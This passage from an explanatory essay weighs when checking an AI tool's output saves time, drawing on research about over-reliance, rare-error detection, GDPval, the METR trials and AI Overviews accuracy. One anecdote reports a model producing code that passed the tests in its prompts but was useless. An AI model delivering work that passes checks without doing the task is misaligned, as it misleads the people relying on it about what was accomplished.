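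The company would then repeat the test on names from a new region or a newly acquired business. It would also retest whenever the model, the prompt or a connected tool changes, as Pan, Hong and Xie recommend in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). If flagged names were still wrong more than 17% of the time, and unflagged names less often, the company could keep checking selectively. If both rates were above 17%, or both below it, the flag would no longer help, and the company would have to treat all names alike until it found a better flag.

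## Whether people accept the right answers and catch the wrong ones

Most ways of using a fallible tool depend on a person's judgement. A clerk may check the matcher's answers, a manager may decide that its track record is good enough, and someone has to choose which jobs to give it. Only an exact method avoids this, and only for inputs that meet its specification. The registry example mostly leaves out the clerk's own mistakes, but experiments suggest that a clerk would make them when looking at an answer the tool has already given.

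### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a tool's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts a wrong answer over-relies on the tool, and someone who rejects a right answer under-relies on it. John Lee and Katrina See made appropriate reliance the goal in a 2004 review of trust in automation. They treated trust as a person's judgement that someone or something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is what the person then does.

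Suppose three clerks each review the matcher's 10,000 answers, of which 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong.

| Clerk | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 500 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Catches 70% of errors, rejects 2% of right answers | 150 | 190 | 96.6% |
| Catches 90% of errors, rejects 10% of right answers | 50 | 950 | 90.0% |

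The share of appropriate decisions is a poor measure because it ranks the clerk who never checks the answers above the suspicious clerk, who lets through a tenth as many errors. It also counts both kinds of failure equally, although an accepted error takes 30 minutes to sort out and a rejected right answer wastes only the 5 minutes needed to match the name by hand. On those figures, the three clerks lose 15,000, 5,450 and 6,250 minutes, not counting review time.

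### What people say and what they do

Many studies measure how much people say they trust a tool but not whether they accept its answers. What people say can be a poor predictor of what they do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for a task with how often people used it. Almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. About 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. The gap was significant for 8 of the 12 easy tasks but only 3 of the 12 difficult ones, so people's accounts of their reliance may be less accurate for easy tasks, where they have less need of the tool.

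In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a semester's courses with a simulated human adviser, who sometimes overlooked an invalid choice. In some groups, an AI assistant then helped to catch the mistake, and everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but they didn't trust the AI assistant more for helping to correct it. The study measured only what participants said, and nobody had to decide whether to accept a schedule, so it shows how people assign blame and credit but not whether they would have noticed a bad schedule themselves.

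### Complacency and rare errors

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran a classic experiment on over-reliance, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability was constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

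After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. The researchers called this complacency. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. A clerk who checks matches between phone calls may therefore miss more errors than one who sets aside an hour just for checking.

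Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with visual searches, in which people look for a target among other objects. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. The paper also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, whose targets can be far rarer.

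The usual explanation, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one and stop searching sooner, so both correct detections and false alarms fall. Some laboratory misses are slips. In one set of tests, people often answered too quickly but caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response. A clerk who can reopen a match may therefore do better than the laboratory figures suggest, but only if something prompts a second look.

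The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

If a clerk's detection of errors followed the same pattern, a better matcher could leave more undetected errors. Suppose a certain kind of error affects 1% of 100,000 answers. The clerk would miss 80 of those 1,000 errors. A new version that reduced the rate to 0.15% would make only 150 errors, but the clerk would miss about 110 of them. Real clerks won't have the same detection rates as players of a game, and the new version would leave fewer undetected errors as long as the clerk caught at least 47% of the 150.

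Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. The registry company would still gain if each extra error caught came with fewer than five extra false alarms, because catching an error saves 25 minutes (30 minutes of sorting out, less 5 for matching the name by hand) and a false alarm wastes 5.

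### Giving up on a tool that errs

People can also reject a tool that would have helped them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts a 2015 study in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were especially reluctant to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A clerk who abandoned the matcher after seeing a few mistakes would spend 5 minutes on each name, instead of losing an average of 1.5 minutes to unchecked errors.

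The original experiments used simple forecasting algorithms. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 US adults ten of the tool's attempts, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then wrote their own instructions and bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the intended diagram. The auction's rules made it sensible to bid exactly what they thought using the tool was worth, so someone who expected it to succeed 60% of the time should have bid 30 cents.

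| Successes people saw | Average bid | Expected success rate that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

People used the tool less when it made more errors, but they didn't abandon it. When the success rate they saw was 40 percentage points lower, the rate implied by their bids was only 12 points lower. People bid much less than the tool's record seemed to justify when they had seen a good tool, but only slightly less when they had seen a poor one. The low bids don't necessarily show distrust of the tool, since some participants may have doubted their own instructions or disliked gambling.

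Correcting a tool's mistakes can also lower people's opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, used a simulated system that found objects in photographs and drew boxes around them. People who adjusted the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Whether they believed the system was learning from them made no difference. Participants in every group thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same.

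In two further experiments, people adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic, where the right choice of words is partly a matter of opinion. Adjusting the list had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and participants thought the system was improving when it wasn't. Matching supplier names is more like drawing boxes, because there is usually one right answer, so a clerk who spends all day fixing the matcher's errors may come to underrate it. But these results are all ratings, and Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are more likely to use an imperfect system if they can correct its errors, so the clerk might complain about the matcher and still use it.

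### From one answer to the next task

A person who has seen a tool succeed at one task has to guess which other tasks it can do. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Gans notes that the model substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar. The consultants did worse when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the model. Current models can do far more, but users still have to judge which harder tasks the models can do.

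Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge an AI system as if it were a person. They gave 414 problems from school mathematics tests to an early version of ChatGPT, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. But when 911 participants predicted its answers, they expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

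In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI system, and learned after each choice whether the answer was right. The problems came in two colours:

| Problems | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to give the blue problems to the human and the green ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 55% of participants ended up with this policy and 34% gave every problem to the AI. When the researchers removed these human touches and called the AI a "black box", 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% gave every problem to the AI.

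At the end, participants assigned ten problems of each colour to either the AI or the human. On average, the best policy gets 14.4 of the 20 right, giving everything to the AI gets 13.2, and giving everything to the human gets 10.1. Relying too much on the AI was therefore a much smaller mistake here than refusing to use it. The ranking could change if a wrong answer did more harm on blue problems than on green ones.

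Similarly, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. A clerk who finds that the matcher handles long foreign names well may assume that it also handles short domestic ones well, even though several companies often share a short domestic name.

Because of this tendency, a better model can do worse in use. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers, across 79 kinds of task. They found that when mistakes are costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. In the formula for average error, a new model may lower e(x) for most kinds of input but also change p(x) by leading people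 to use it where e(x) is still high.

The diagram experiment supports this view only in part. Anthis and colleagues expected people to bid less if the tool had failed on simple diagrams than on complicated ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after the simple failures and 25 cents after the complicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, people who saw the simple failures lowered their ratings more. The researchers suggest that people may accept odd patterns of error if they can see them clearly. The errors in their test were all at one end of the range of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to notice. A matcher's errors on supplier names are much less orderly.

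### Stated confidence and disclosed limitations

Developers often try to prevent over-reliance by warning users about a tool's weaknesses or showing its confidence. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such warnings on 418 adults in the UK. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions with a program's estimate of how likely each was to be melanoma, a type of skin cancer. A second score showed how closely the picture resembled those the program had learned from, and a map highlighted the areas that had influenced the estimate.

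Before starting, five groups of participants got different introductions to the program. One group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the prediction. Only this warning had a reliable effect on how well people's ratings of single predictions matched the program's performance, and the effect was small and inconsistent. The set of 15 pictures a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in this match, and the introduction explained only about 3% more.

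People's ratings didn't become better calibrated as they worked through the pictures, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right. Many people who use a matcher don't learn this either, because it gives no sign when it is wrong. The participants also hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether the warning would have led anyone to ignore a bad prediction.

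Displays can also be confusing. One picture had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. The low reliability score means users should treat the prediction with caution, but someone who looks mainly at the melanoma score could take it as near certain.

According to earlier studies cited by Ventura and colleagues, people's reliance on a system usually depends more on the accuracy they see for themselves than on a stated accuracy or confidence level. A notice that the matcher is "95% accurate" may therefore have little effect on a clerk who has just seen it make three mistakes, or none. Even a clerk who followed the confidence scores exactly would benefit only if the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

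*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* mentions a 2026 study in which unreliable AI advice could make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. In such a case, asking users whether they feel sure of an answer would be a misleading way to check it.

### Training and forced checking

Making people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's can reduce over-reliance. Ventura and colleagues cite an experiment in which this worked and could also improve the final decisions. But a clerk who does this with supplier names has already matched each name by hand, so the matcher adds only a second opinion. The method suits large payments, or the random sample in an audit, better than the whole list.

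Information about a tool's faults can help if it is specific enough. A 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, which Kim, Daneshi and colleagues cite, found that feedback about an aid's limitations and typical errors helped people avoid both kinds of failure. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" is much less specific because it applies equally to every answer. The registry company could instead tell its clerk that the matcher often confuses companies with nearly the same name, and show examples from the audit.

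Practice alone may not be enough. Even with feedback after every choice, a third of the people in the mathematics experiment were still giving every problem to the humanlike AI after 60 decisions. The experiment also used colours to sort the problems for them, and a list of supplier names has no such sorting.

Because feedback helped in the searches for rare targets, the company could mix known wrong matches into the clerk's work and reveal afterwards which ones the clerk missed. This would also directly measure how often the clerk catches errors. If the company hid 100 wrong matches among 10,000 from the clerk's normal work and the clerk caught 70, the clerk's true detection rate for errors like these would probably be between 60% and 79%. The clerk's rejections of matches that turn out to be right would measure under-reliance. Hiding many more errors would spoil the test, because errors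 would no longer be rare and the clerk would catch more of them than usual.

### Invented citations in court filings

People sometimes skip a check even when it is easy. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the story would spread and protect other lawyers from the same mistake. Checking whether a case exists usually takes only a search of court records, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this.

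Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of legal decisions that involve AI hallucinations. It contained 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 by late November 2026.

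New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the decline may disappear as more cases are found. The database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025 but now has 944 from before 2026, so roughly 250 older cases must have been added later.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people check more often. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist with a quick search, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents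 before answering.

Nobody can calculate how often people skip the check from Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits fake citations that nobody noticed. The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown, but it must be large. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

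Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Some of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a court case, or where to look one up. Lawyers have less excuse, because they know how to find a case and may face penalties for citing one that doesn't exist. UNC Law Library mentions a change to court rules that requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. A rule like this gives people another reason to check, but someone could still sign the statement without checking. Courts could automatically compare citations with their records, which would catch invented cases even if nobody else had looked.

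### Low stakes in the laboratory

People may take more care when they have more to lose than participants in most experiments do. A successful diagram earned participants 50 cents, and the best tenth of participants in the skin lesion study received a bonus of £1.50. Someone who will have to explain a misdirected payment to an employer has a stronger reason to look closely. The citation cases show that high stakes don't always prevent over-reliance, but we can't tell how much the stakes help without knowing how many filings were properly checked.

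Professional skill doesn't guarantee good use of a tool either. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which good AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. Radiologists and baggage screeners also have high miss rates, which suggests that the difficulty with rare targets isn't limited to games and student volunteers.

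In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux recorded whether people went on to use a real tool after seeing it fail. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some failed answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that is usually right. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable misreadings of the question than others. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

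Of the parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. About 6 of them (1.3%) later used the chatbot, compared with about 15 of the others (3.3%). Because these counts are small, the difference in use is less certain than the difference in choices.

The parents under-relied on a good tool after seeing its mistakes, while the people who filed invented citations had seen only plausible text. If this explains the difference, people might treat two matchers with the same error rate very differently. A clerk might stop using one that confuses a bakery with a bank, but keep accepting answers from one whose wrong matches are always companies with similar names.

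## Whether checking leaves a saving

A clerk who checks the matcher's answers will miss some of the errors, so a checked answer has three costs. The first is the check itself, the second is redoing the work when the check catches an error, and the third is the damage when it doesn't. Suppose a check takes v minutes, the tool is wrong with probability e, and the clerk misses a share m of its errors. If redoing an answer takes c minutes and a missed error wastes L minutes, the expected cost is

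v + e(1 − m)c + e · m · L.

In the registry example, a check takes 1 minute, matching a name by hand takes 5, and a missed error adds 30. If the clerk misses 30% of errors, the average time per name is 1 + 12.5e minutes, where e is the tool's error rate.

| Names | Error rate | Accept unchecked | Check the answer | Match by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 0.3 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 5 minutes |
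| All | 5% | 1.5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Hard | 41% | 12.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 5 minutes |

Checking all 10,000 answers takes 16,250 minutes, about a third of what the clerk would need without the matcher. But accepting every answer unchecked takes only 15,000 minutes, so checking adds 1,250 minutes.

Checking takes less time than accepting if v < e(1 − m)(L − c), which here means an error rate above 5.7%. It takes less time than matching by hand if the error rate is below 32%. Easy names have error rates below this range and hard names have error rates above it, so a clerk who could tell them apart would check neither kind. Checking saves time on names in between, such as the 800 that scored 70 to 79 in the earlier table of confidence scores. The matcher gets 10% of those wrong, and checking them would reduce the best total in that table from 8,300 minutes to 7,700. A company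 that knows only the 5% average can't tell which names are in the range.

The range of error rates at which checking is the best choice also depends on how many errors the clerk misses. If the clerk misses half of them, the range shrinks to between 8% and 23%. If the clerk misses more than 76%, checking is not the best choice at any error rate. False alarms narrow the range a little further, since rejecting 2% of right answers would add about 0.1 minutes per name.

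### How long to check

The clerk could also spend less than a minute on each check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each extra minute finds the same share of the remaining errors. If one minute finds 70% of errors, two minutes find 91% and 20 seconds find about a third. For a name with a 5% chance of error, the best check lasts 20 seconds, for a total of 1.4 minutes per name. It is best not to check an easy name at all. A hard name is best checked for about two minutes, which makes its total nearly the same as matching by hand.

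In this model, someone who knows the tool's error rate and checks for the best length of time leaves the same share of all answers wrong whatever that rate is, as long as it is high enough to need checking. In the registry example that share is 3.3%, which is about two thirds of the tool's errors at a 5% error rate but only 8% of them at a 41% error rate. A better tool therefore makes the work faster but not more accurate, until it is good enough to use unchecked. This result depends on the assumed pattern of search, and Lijo shows that it does not hold exactly under other patterns.

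Someone who underestimates the error rate will check too little. Lijo calculates that underestimating it tenfold loses nearly five times as much as overestimating it tenfold, if the tool errs often enough to need checking in either case. Lijo tested the effect of underestimating on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs and could look up each of nine figures. The instructions said that a lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and let 22.5% of briefs through with a wrong figure. By those figures, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors. The result concerns one model that was told how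 much time lookups and missed errors would take, and people may behave differently.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that small differences in skill can also completely change the best choice for a worker who can do a task, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. If every supplier name had a 5% chance of error, a clerk who caught 79% of errors in a one-minute check should check nothing, while one who caught 81% should check everything. Huang and colleagues add that workers weigh the consequences for themselves, which may differ from those for their employer. If another department sorts out misdirected payments, the clerk saves time by accepting every answer, while the company bears the cost of the errors.

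### Glyph's fraction and Bowman's three factors

Two programmers have published simpler ways to decide whether a language model is worth using. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, divides the time spent on a model by the time it saves:

(W + I + C + E) / (P × H).

Here W is the time to write a prompt, I is the time spent waiting for an answer, C is the time to check it, and E is the price of the model converted into working time. P is the chance that an answer is good enough, and H is how long the person would need without the model. Dividing by P accounts for repeated attempts, since a model that succeeds one time in three needs three attempts on average. A result above 1 means the model wastes time.

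Glyph gives the example of a task that takes 45 minutes without a model. Each attempt with a model takes 5 minutes to write the prompt, 1 to wait and 5 to check the answer. If the model needs two attempts on average, the task takes 0.49 times as long as it would without the model. This fraction rises to 0.98 with four attempts and 1.22 with five. Glyph thinks people tend to underestimate the checking time and overestimate the chance that an answer is right, because they remember the one prompt that saved four hours better than the many that each wasted ten minutes. Checking also takes colleagues' time, for example when a junior programmer believes a wrong answer and a senior one has to fix the result. Glyph wrote in August 2025 that models usually need more than one attempt, and current models succeed much more often.

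The fraction assumes that every check catches every error and that another attempt may well succeed. But checks miss some of the matcher's errors, and another attempt returns the same wrong company. For hard names, Glyph's formula puts the cost of a checked answer at 1/(0.59 × 5) = 0.34 times that of matching by hand. The formula that includes missed errors puts it at 1.2 times.

Bowman asks three questions in *Against Vibes*. How much work is it to describe the task to the model, compared with doing it? How much work is it to verify the result, compared with verifying something made by hand? And does only the product matter, or does the process of making it matter too?

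The first question had opposite answers for two of Bowman's own tasks. One was to write a program that translates a private notation for grammars into Haskell code. After eight hours of prompting, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced code that passed the tests in the prompts but was useless, and Bowman could have written the 300 to 400 lines in less time. The other was to install a program whose name Bowman had forgotten. The request "install that x11 fake gui thing" was enough, and Bowman could see at a glance that the resulting one-line command was right.

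The second question covers something Glyph's fraction leaves out. People also check their own work, and usually find that easier because they know how they made it. Bowman expects verification to get harder as models improve, since the remaining errors will be subtler. The third question can rule out using a model however much time it would save. A student writes a standard program to learn, and a programmer may learn more from designing research software than from having it. Doing the work by hand hardly matters for supplier names, unless that is how new clerks get to know the suppliers.

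Describing a task and checking the result still cost money when another AI does both. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether a leading model could save money by giving coding work to a smaller one and verifying the results. In one set of tasks, the leading model's fees per verified success were about 8.6 times as high as when it did the work itself.

### OpenAI's estimates for professional work

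OpenAI's GDPval test estimates these costs for office work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, supplied tasks from their own jobs. Other experts then compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than the experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that this figure counts only the models' running time and fees.

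Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also calculated the speed with review included. On 220 tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. They assumed that the expert would redo the whole task unless the model's version was better than a human's. For GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons, the expected time is

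4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

or 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone.

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speed without review | Speed with one attempt, review and rework | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

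The fastest model was the only one that made the experts slower, because they would have rejected most of its work after reviewing it.

Some of the assumptions tend to understate the saving. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version, so an expert might have used or repaired it. The graders also had at least two versions to compare, and reviewing one may take less than 109 minutes. The estimates also leave out the time people spend reviewing each other's work. Other assumptions tend to overstate the saving. The estimates assume that the review catches every bad result, and they leave out the cost of disasters, although experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

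If failed work took no time to fix, GPT-5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as the expert (404/113.5). Lijo points out that even a perfect model that takes as long as GPT-5 could not exceed this, because the expert still spends 109 minutes on the review. The models in the table are now old. Under the same assumptions, a newer model whose work experts accepted 80% of the time would be about twice as fast as the expert, and further gains in quality would increase the speed less than a faster review would.

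### METR's trials with programmers

Estimates like these can be wrong about how people work in practice, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

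The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Screen recordings show that they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and were idle slightly more than when they worked without AI. Becker and colleagues think the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects contributed to the slowdown, and warn that AI may well speed up work on new or unfamiliar code.

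Lijo reanalysed the data using a stricter method for such a small group and got an interval that just includes zero. The average also gives little information about single tasks, because each task was done only once, either with or without AI. The data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning programmers and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Pay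 had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour.

In a May survey by METR (2026), the median answer was that AI had made people three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The lowest estimates of value came from METR's own staff, who may have remembered that programmers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. AI tools have probably begun to save experienced programmers time, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

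### Reviewers with more to review

A tool that saves one programmer time can make more work for another. Programmers usually submit changes as "pull requests", which a colleague reviews before they are merged into the software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. They had roughly doubled them by April 2026. By then, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

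The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than others of the same size by the same author.

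The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This could mean that the automated reviews caught enough of the errors, or that many of the earlier human reviews had been unnecessary, as the registry figures would suggest for easy names. But He and colleagues caution that the reversal rate misses some defects and code that will be hard to maintain, so some of the harm may not have appeared yet.

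Other 2026 studies also find more work for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, although He and colleagues found no such increase. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the most to review may be the most likely to try AI. But *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. After adoption, the people in charge of the projects dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

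The developers in Newman and colleagues' survey preferred to move the checking back to the person who submits the code. That person knows what the change is for, so they may be able to check it faster. Having to check their own output also gives them less reason to submit more than they can check.

Often no person checks the work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in popular open-source projects, 61% of pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest were reviewed only by AI agents. Some people may have looked without leaving a comment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that unchecked work will become more common because producing work with AI is getting cheaper faster than verifying it. Christian Catalini, a co-author, compares the unverified work to a debt that will come due, in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*. The registry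 formula supports the comparison only for work with a high enough error rate. If the error rate falls as quickly as the volume grows, accepting more answers unchecked can be the right decision.

### Google's AI Overviews

A tool can become more accurate and harder to check at the same time. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers. It ran the test in October, when the Gemini 2 model wrote the answers, and again in February, after Gemini 3 had replaced it. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked websites did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

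By these figures, the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. Lack of full support also became a weaker sign that an answer was wrong. Even if every wrong answer lacked full support, 68% of the answers without it were right in October and 85% in February, so someone who rejected every answer that the links didn't fully support would have rejected mostly correct ones.

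These figures make checking look somewhat harder than it is. Oumi counted an answer as fully supported only if the links backed up every statement in it, including details nobody had asked about. It also checked the answers only against the passages Google had linked to, though the support may have been elsewhere on the page.

Some errors took only a glance to find. A man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died read that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a link to a news story about it. An error about Bob Marley's home would have taken longer to find. Google's answer said the home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Of the three linked pages, one gave no date, one was vague, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. Sometimes the source itself is false. A BBC podcast host published a joke article that ranked him first among technology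 journalists at eating hot dogs. A day later Google repeated the claim and cited the contest he had invented, so a user who followed the link would have found support for it.

Google objected that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a version Google corrected. That addresses the objection about wrong answers better than the one about what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary searches may well be lower. The newspaper also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. With 5 trillion searches a year and the test's 9% error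 rate, the figure would be about 51 million if every search produced an AI Overview, and about 25 million if half did. Both estimates would be lower if ordinary searches are easier than the test.

AI models also did the grading, and Oumi, which sells tools for building such models, checked only a small sample of the grades by hand. Grading errors would affect the accuracy figures less than the support figures, because comparing an answer with a known date is easier than deciding whether a web page supports a whole paragraph.

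Google tells users in small print to double-check the answers. Bowman argues that checking a search answer means doing the search anyway, so the AI's work is wasted. In the formula, this makes v as large as c, so a checked answer never takes less work than an ordinary search. Bowman's argument is too pessimistic when one click confirms the answer, but that was possible less often in February than in October. Whether unchecked answers are worth having depends on how often people would go wrong without them. The Decoder notes that the study didn't compare AI Overviews with ordinary search results.

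## How general matchers compare with exact and purpose-built ones

Researchers in record linkage have run exact comparisons, purpose-built programs and general-purpose language models on the same records and counted the mistakes each made. The case for using a general tool depends partly on these results, because a company has little reason to choose one for a job that a cheaper specialised tool does better.

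### How each method decides

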